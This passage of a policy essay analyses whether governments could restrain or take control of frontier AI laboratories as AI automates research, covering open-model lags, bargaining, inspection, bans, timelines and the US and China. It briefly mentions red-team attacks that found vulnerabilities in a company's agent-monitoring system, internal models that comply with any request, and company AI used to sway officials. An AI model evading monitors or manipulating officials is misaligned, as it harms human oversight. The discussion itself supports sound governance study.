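A government with enough chips could run an open model, which anyone can download, without a laboratory's consent. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis by Edwards and Emberson, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. If that lag held while automation tripled the leading laboratory's pace of progress, the open model would be behind by a year of progress at the old pace. If the pace rose tenfold, it would be behind by more than three years of such progress.

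The true gap between open and closed models may also be larger than the published one, because outsiders can compare open models only with the closed models they can test. If a developer had used its best model privately for three months, open models would be about seven months behind it. Keeping that model private would also prevent the makers of open models from distilling it.

Someone who stole a model before its release could close the gap completely for a while. But if the company were working three times as fast, the stolen copy would also go out of date three times as fast, so the thief would have to keep stealing. Theft by a foreign state would not help the US government, and would give officials a reason to protect the company. IFP recommends that federal agencies write security guidelines for model weights and help companies prevent foreign rivals from distilling their models. Both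 measures would help preserve the American lead over China, but also the leading company's lead over everyone else.

### What a lead is worth against a government

Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones, including leads within a country. But the US government is a potential customer and regulator of Anthropic and OpenAI, not a rival developer. It can buy their systems and inspect or forbid their work, and a growing lead affects each of these powers differently.

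#### Buying

Suppose an agency can do work worth 80 with the best rival's model and 100 with the leading company's. The leading company's model adds 20, which the two sides split equally under the sharing rule from the earlier bargaining examples. The company gets 10 and the agency keeps 90. If the company's lead grows so that its model makes the agency's work worth 300, while the rival's still makes it worth 80, the company gets 110 and the agency keeps 190. The agency is much better off, but it would now lose 110 if the deal collapsed, compared with 10 at the start.

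An agency that depends on a company's model loses even more if negotiations break down. Over time, the agency builds software around the model, trains staff to use it and designs procedures that rely on it. If the burden of switching to the rival reduces the value of the agency's outside option from 80 to 50, the company's share rises from 110 to 125. The Department of War broke with Anthropic in 2026 even though it needed Claude, so its dependence had not yet given the company a veto.

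Faster AI progress would probably increase this dependence. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments use AI to speed up their own policy work, because people alone could not keep up with an intelligence explosion. Officials might then ask a company's model how to regulate that company. They could check the advice with a rival's model, but if the company had a large lead, the rival's model would be less able to find subtle faults. A government that wants to stay independent therefore has a reason to keep several developers close to the frontier, even if one of them offers a better product.

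#### Inspecting

When a company releases a model, users, researchers, journalists and competitors learn something about it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that outsiders cannot learn this way about a system used only inside the company. Officials cannot find out independently which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Testing the public version may not help much, because companies often use internal versions that comply with any request.

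Automation removes some of the visible signs that a company is expanding its research. A company that wants 500 more researchers has to recruit them, and they talk to friends and publish papers. It can start 500 more agents without anyone outside noticing. But agents also leave written records, and an official with the legal right to read them could learn more about the agents' work than about a human researcher's. How much officials can see therefore depends more on the law than on whether people or machines do the research.

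So far the law gives officials little information about how developers use AI internally. Two state laws from 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, explicitly cover internal use. They require developers to send quarterly summaries of the risks, but not the test data behind them, and neither law provides for independent verification. Developers must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A proposed federal law would let regulators request code, data and model weights, but they could enforce the law only against systems that a company had released.

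These timetables also assume a steady pace of research. If research moved three times as fast, a quarterly summary would cover what used to be nine months of progress, and some of the systems it described might already be obsolete.

Charnock and colleagues suggest more useful disclosures, such as how long agents work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process human experts review. Developers could object that disclosing a shift towards internal research would push rivals to do the same. Under the proposal, they could share the sensitive parts only with regulators or with outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

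Outsiders can learn a lot when a company gives them access. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The government has fewer people who could do such work. IFP thinks policymakers are poorly equipped to measure AI progress and recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would advise senior officials directly.

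Embedded evaluators could learn more about what happens inside a laboratory. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. However, Anthropic said it could not publicly share some information, such as details of its compute and training. Outsiders need much of this to estimate how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating.

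OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

Companies and evaluators have also disagreed over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

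Evaluators can also have financial ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and already ran a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

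Even good evaluators would not keep the government reliably informed, because the arrangements are voluntary and a company could end them just when its research began to accelerate. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

Officials might also hear from employees, but staff may have become more cautious after OpenAI dismissed three people in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever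 is right, fear of dismissal could reduce leaks long before automation shrinks the workforce.

A government could also offer companies energy and stronger security in return for information about their internal systems, as Stix and colleagues suggest. Companies need both, so officials could learn more this way than through voluntary disclosure, provided they made the offer before a developer had secured all the electricity it wanted.

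#### Forbidding

A state needs to know less about a model to ban it than to inspect it, so a lead of 15 months instead of three would not have protected Anthropic from the June 2026 order to suspend access to Fable 5. But if a ban applied only to release, the developer could keep using the model for research that nobody outside could match. The company would lose income, but its technical lead might grow.

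To stop the lead from growing, the government would have to stop or slow the research. Officials could cut off a data centre's electricity, but that would also interrupt services that customers and other agencies rely on. Chan and colleagues suggest working with data centre operators to develop ways to pause particular research workloads. Doing so would mean telling research apart from ordinary use, which again requires access to the company's internal work.

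The government would also have to act in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines history running ten times as fast, so that President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison illustrates how institutions keep their old schedules while technology accelerates. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance. If AI progressed ten times as fast as before, it would advance as much in those 15 days as it used to in five months.

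Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare their powers in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. But officials might still choose not to use those powers, because their agencies depended on the company or because they feared falling behind China. The company might also use its private systems to win these officials over. IFP calls such risks speculative, but notes that companies have often exploited imbalances of power.

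These powers could also create the kind of lead they are meant to prevent. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every developer except a favoured one. That company would then owe its lead to the state, and could lose that lead if it fell out of favour.

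## Which effect would come first, in the United States, China and other states

The erosion thesis and the head-start thesis can both be true, because they describe different stages of automation. Full automation could make a laboratory easy to take over, but earlier automation could already have put it too far ahead for any government to restrain. The outcome depends on the order of three events: the government gains control of the laboratory, the laboratory's lead becomes too large for a government to restrain it, and AI takes over the last research task that needs people.

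### Three possible orders

If the government takes control of a laboratory early, it still needs the researchers. They can resign, so it has to offer terms that enough of them will accept. It may have to do this when the few people doing the tasks not yet automated are at their most valuable.

If the company keeps its lead, it pulls further ahead until officials rely on its systems for their own work and cannot tell what it is doing internally. The company may still employ many researchers at that point, since partial automation could be enough to produce the lead.

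Under late control, AI does all the research before the company has built such a lead, and the government then takes over a laboratory that can run without its researchers. jhallard's "nationalization by patience" depends on events happening in this order.

Suppose full automation is 18 months away, and the company's lead becomes too large for the government to check six months after that. Suppose also that control takes 12 months to put in place once the government decides on it, because the government has to pass a law, defend it in court and recruit people. To act in time, the government would have to decide within the next 12 months, at least six months before full automation.

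| Month of the decision | Month of control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | Early control, with the staff still needed |
| 9 | 21 | Late control, with AI doing all the research |
| 15 | 27 | Lasting lead, because control comes three months too late |

The government gets late control only if it decides between months 6 and 12, at least six months before full automation, when nobody could be sure that full automation was coming. If officials had prepared their powers and found people in advance, so that they needed only two months, they could decide between months 16 and 22. Most of that window would fall after full automation, when they could see whether the research ran without people.

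The months are invented, but the length of the window always equals the time between full automation and a lead too large for the government to check. There may be no window at all. In the ten-step example, a laboratory that had automated nine steps worked about nine times faster and still needed people for the tenth. If that speed were enough to give it such a lead, a government that waited until the staff were unnecessary would act too late.

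How quickly a government can act depends on what it wants to do. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of receiving an order, while an appeals court took 200 days to rule on a supply chain designation. Dario Amodei leans towards expecting governments to be slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

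### What the published scenarios assume

Several writers have described how they expect governments to become involved. Their scenarios are arguments and cannot show which effect will come first, but they make clear what each order of events would require of the staff.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the state would take control early. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that a government project would be under way by 2028 at the latest. He thought this could happen without formal nationalisation. The laboratories might "voluntarily" merge, or deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

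His main precedent is the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the United States did not launch a full-scale effort until December 1941. This supports the claim that governments start late and then move quickly, but it is weaker support for the assumption that researchers would cooperate. The physicists who built the bomb were joining a war effort, and no private company was offering them a fortune to build one elsewhere. AI researchers have well-paid alternatives, and many have already objected to military uses of their work.

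Security officials might not want all of these researchers anyway. Harris and Harris (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI of how a national project could succeed. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. They also considered staff a major risk, because a large fraction of the researchers are Chinese nationals and China's government is known to exploit family and financial ties. Excluding Chinese nationals would make a project safer from spies but deprive it of much of the talent it needed.

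Full automation would remove that conflict, which gives a security-minded government a reason to wait. But if China is stealing the laboratories' advances, each month of waiting also helps China. Harris and Harris suggest that Chinese officials may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than American officials do, because American agencies cannot lawfully spy on American companies.

Their evidence on the pace of automation is less convincing. Insiders told them that AI wrote as much as half of their laboratory's code in February 2025, but Anthropic put its own share at a low single-digit percentage until that month. The insiders may have worked elsewhere or counted differently, but the gap is so large that such estimates are a poor basis for predicting when a takeover might happen.

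In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out that the Defense Production Act might let the president control the distribution of computing resources, which could leave too little for anyone outside a government project to train a frontier model. The government could then gain control early without seizing a company, although lawyers dispute whether the act grants this power. She takes no position on whether a government project is likely or desirable.

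Her safeguards depend heavily on staff. Technical teams would be the first to notice a dangerous ability, so she would give them an emergency channel to the project's leaders, a protected way to dissent and the power to trigger a pause. These measures suit early control, because under late control there might be no technical team to raise the alarm. For automated research, she proposes that a board with legal authority set limits on what the AI systems may do, and that oversight increase as the research accelerates.

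Other writers expect the government to gain control gradually, a process often called soft nationalisation. The Cairo Review describes three stages. Companies would first have to report on their models, computing clusters and incidents. They would then need permission for some releases and have to give officials access to important training runs. Finally, they would do classified development in secure facilities, in return for priority access to chips and power. The government would seize a laboratory only if these measures failed or there was a crisis.

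Staff would have to change the least under this forecast, because they would keep their employers and their pay. The government would not have to win over a thousand researchers at once or compensate the owners of a company valued at almost $2 trillion. The forecast's weakness is that a laboratory could comply with every reporting and release rule and still widen its lead. Gradual control also takes time, so officials might still be collecting reports when AI takes over the last research tasks.

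AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a developer gaining a large lead and the government making a late attempt at control within months of each other. A fictional American company automates its research during 2027, while the government mostly helps protect it from Chinese spies. Officials demand a share in the company's decisions only after most of its human researchers have stopped being useful. The people who wrote the scenario later estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly two-thirds of the pace they had described. At that pace, a year of the story would take about 18 months. A real government would have more time to prepare, but the slower pace would not give it more reason to do so.

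### The United States

In the United States, private companies have the talent and most of the compute, and officials have little routine control over either. The Cairo Review therefore describes the main American risk as laboratories staying independent until a crisis forces the government to intervene in a rush and improvise the legal basis. It lists four possible triggers: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

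#### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* lists four layers of checks the companies promised. They would monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team test that monitoring, hire an outside auditor to test it again, and ask an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it.

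Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as an apparent move away from the government's voluntary testing, which the president set up in June.

The accord makes early control less likely because it leaves the checking to the companies. It also does little to prevent a lasting lead. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, so officials may learn nothing from them, and no clause limits how fast a company automates its research.

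The administration later added some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. Outsiders will be able to see if a company has hired no auditor, but the accord still sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

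#### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, is one of its vice chairs and is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

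The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting. They may rely on existing law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the task force is considering whether liability laws already cover wrongdoing by AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, another vice chair, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an investigation into several AI companies.

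A reporting system of this kind belongs to the first stage of gradual control. Officials would learn from it when something had gone wrong, but a laboratory could automate most of its research without any reportable incident. To notice a growing lead, officials would need to know how much of the research was done by AI and how quickly the AI was improving. The task force could still make early control more likely, because it puts intelligence and defence officials, who most want guaranteed access to frontier models, in regular contact with the laboratories.

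A government that owned part of a leading AI company would profit from the company's lead, and so would have less reason to limit it. In June, Trump said that a public stake in the laboratories "would be a beautiful thing", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

#### Anthropic's delays

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic was also delaying the initial training of its next model by six weeks, to January. The company would wait longer if safety work fell behind. It will try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

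The 14-day wait would slow a fast company more than a slow one. If Anthropic trained such a model every six months, the wait would take up about 8 percent of the interval. If it trained one every two months, the share would be about 23 percent. Its researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, six weeks of lost work would equal 12 weeks at the old pace. The real loss is probably smaller because only one stage of training has stopped.

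If Anthropic waits alone, a rival may take the lead, since Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could therefore change which company is ahead without giving the government more power over the leader. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, though they may have had other reasons for buying.

The law that Amodei wants would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and would let U.S. states set stricter rules in most areas. It would apply to every American company, so it could slow the leader without helping its domestic rivals. It would make a lasting lead less likely and give officials time to prepare, although they would not learn how to direct a training run just by having the power to block one. The Congress that takes office in January could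 pass the law, but would probably have to overcome opposition from a president who prefers to let companies police themselves.

### China

The Chinese government already has many ways to influence AI companies, including cybersecurity reviews, model registration, public procurement and the allocation of compute. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that it reduces Beijing's need to seize a laboratory. The government could therefore gain a form of early control without a takeover, by asking more of companies that already expect to comply.

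The Chinese state still needs AI companies' researchers. A nationalised laboratory that lost its best people, or that answered mainly to bureaucrats, could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. Chinese officials know this, as their policy documents stress better pay, support for private firms and easier movement between companies and research institutes.

Chinese officials have also tried to stop people and companies from leaving the country. In early 2025 they reportedly advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began to review Meta's purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents founded by Chinese entrepreneurs. The government is treating researchers and their know-how as national assets. Keeping researchers in the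 country prevents American laboratories from hiring them but doesn't ensure that they do their best work.

Scarce chips may make Chinese researchers harder to replace. Chinese companies have much less compute than American ones, so they can run fewer experiments and benefit more from good judgement about which ones to run. They could also run fewer copies of an automated researcher. Full automation might therefore arrive later in China than in the United States, and Chinese staff might keep their leverage for longer, although they have fewer ways to use it against the state.

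The same scarcity strengthens whoever allocates the chips. According to The Cairo Review, the Chinese state is pressing companies to expand their computing capacity and plans to buy and lease computing services. If automation shifts power from researchers to those who control compute, some of that power will go to the government, which already decides who gets compute. A Chinese company is therefore much less likely than an American one to build a lead that its government cannot check. The greater danger for Beijing is that it controls the industry too tightly and drives away the people it needs, long before AI can replace them.

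According to the Cairo Review, the most important reason for China to take direct control of AI development would be evidence that American laboratories had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with other priorities. Chinese analysts already see Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency as proof that the US government and the laboratories are close. If Washington moved American AI researchers to a secure site, as Aschenbrenner predicted, Beijing might do the same with its own, even if it still needed their goodwill.

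### States without laboratories

Most governments have no frontier AI laboratory to take over and no large computing cluster to run one on. They therefore cannot take control of a laboratory early or wait until automation makes its staff unnecessary. The lead that concerns them belongs to companies in another country.

Automation could still help other states, because it would do the work of the people they find hardest to recruit. Based on the ratio of researchers to chips implied by Chan and colleagues' estimate, a country with the equivalent of 5,000 H100 chips could run several thousand automated researchers. Today it might struggle to hire 50 people with frontier experience. The automated researchers could work on medicine, energy or the country's cyber defences.

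The country's relative position would be much worse, since OpenAI was using about 350 times as many chips at the end of 2025. The country would also need the model's weights or permission to rent the model. Rented access can be insecure, as allies found when the June order cut them off from Fable 5 along with everyone else.

Governments are less likely to lose access to an open model, because nobody can withdraw a copy they have already downloaded. The Cairo Review predicts that American interventions will make Chinese open models more attractive abroad for this reason. But open models trail the best closed ones, and the gap could widen if automating AI research speeds up the leading developers.

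A few states without frontier laboratories control resources the laboratories need. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is the clearest case, and automation would make its chips more valuable. Other countries can offer land and electricity for data centres. A host government could shut down or seize a foreign company's data centre, but it could not continue the research without the model weights, and it might need an American export licence for replacement chips.
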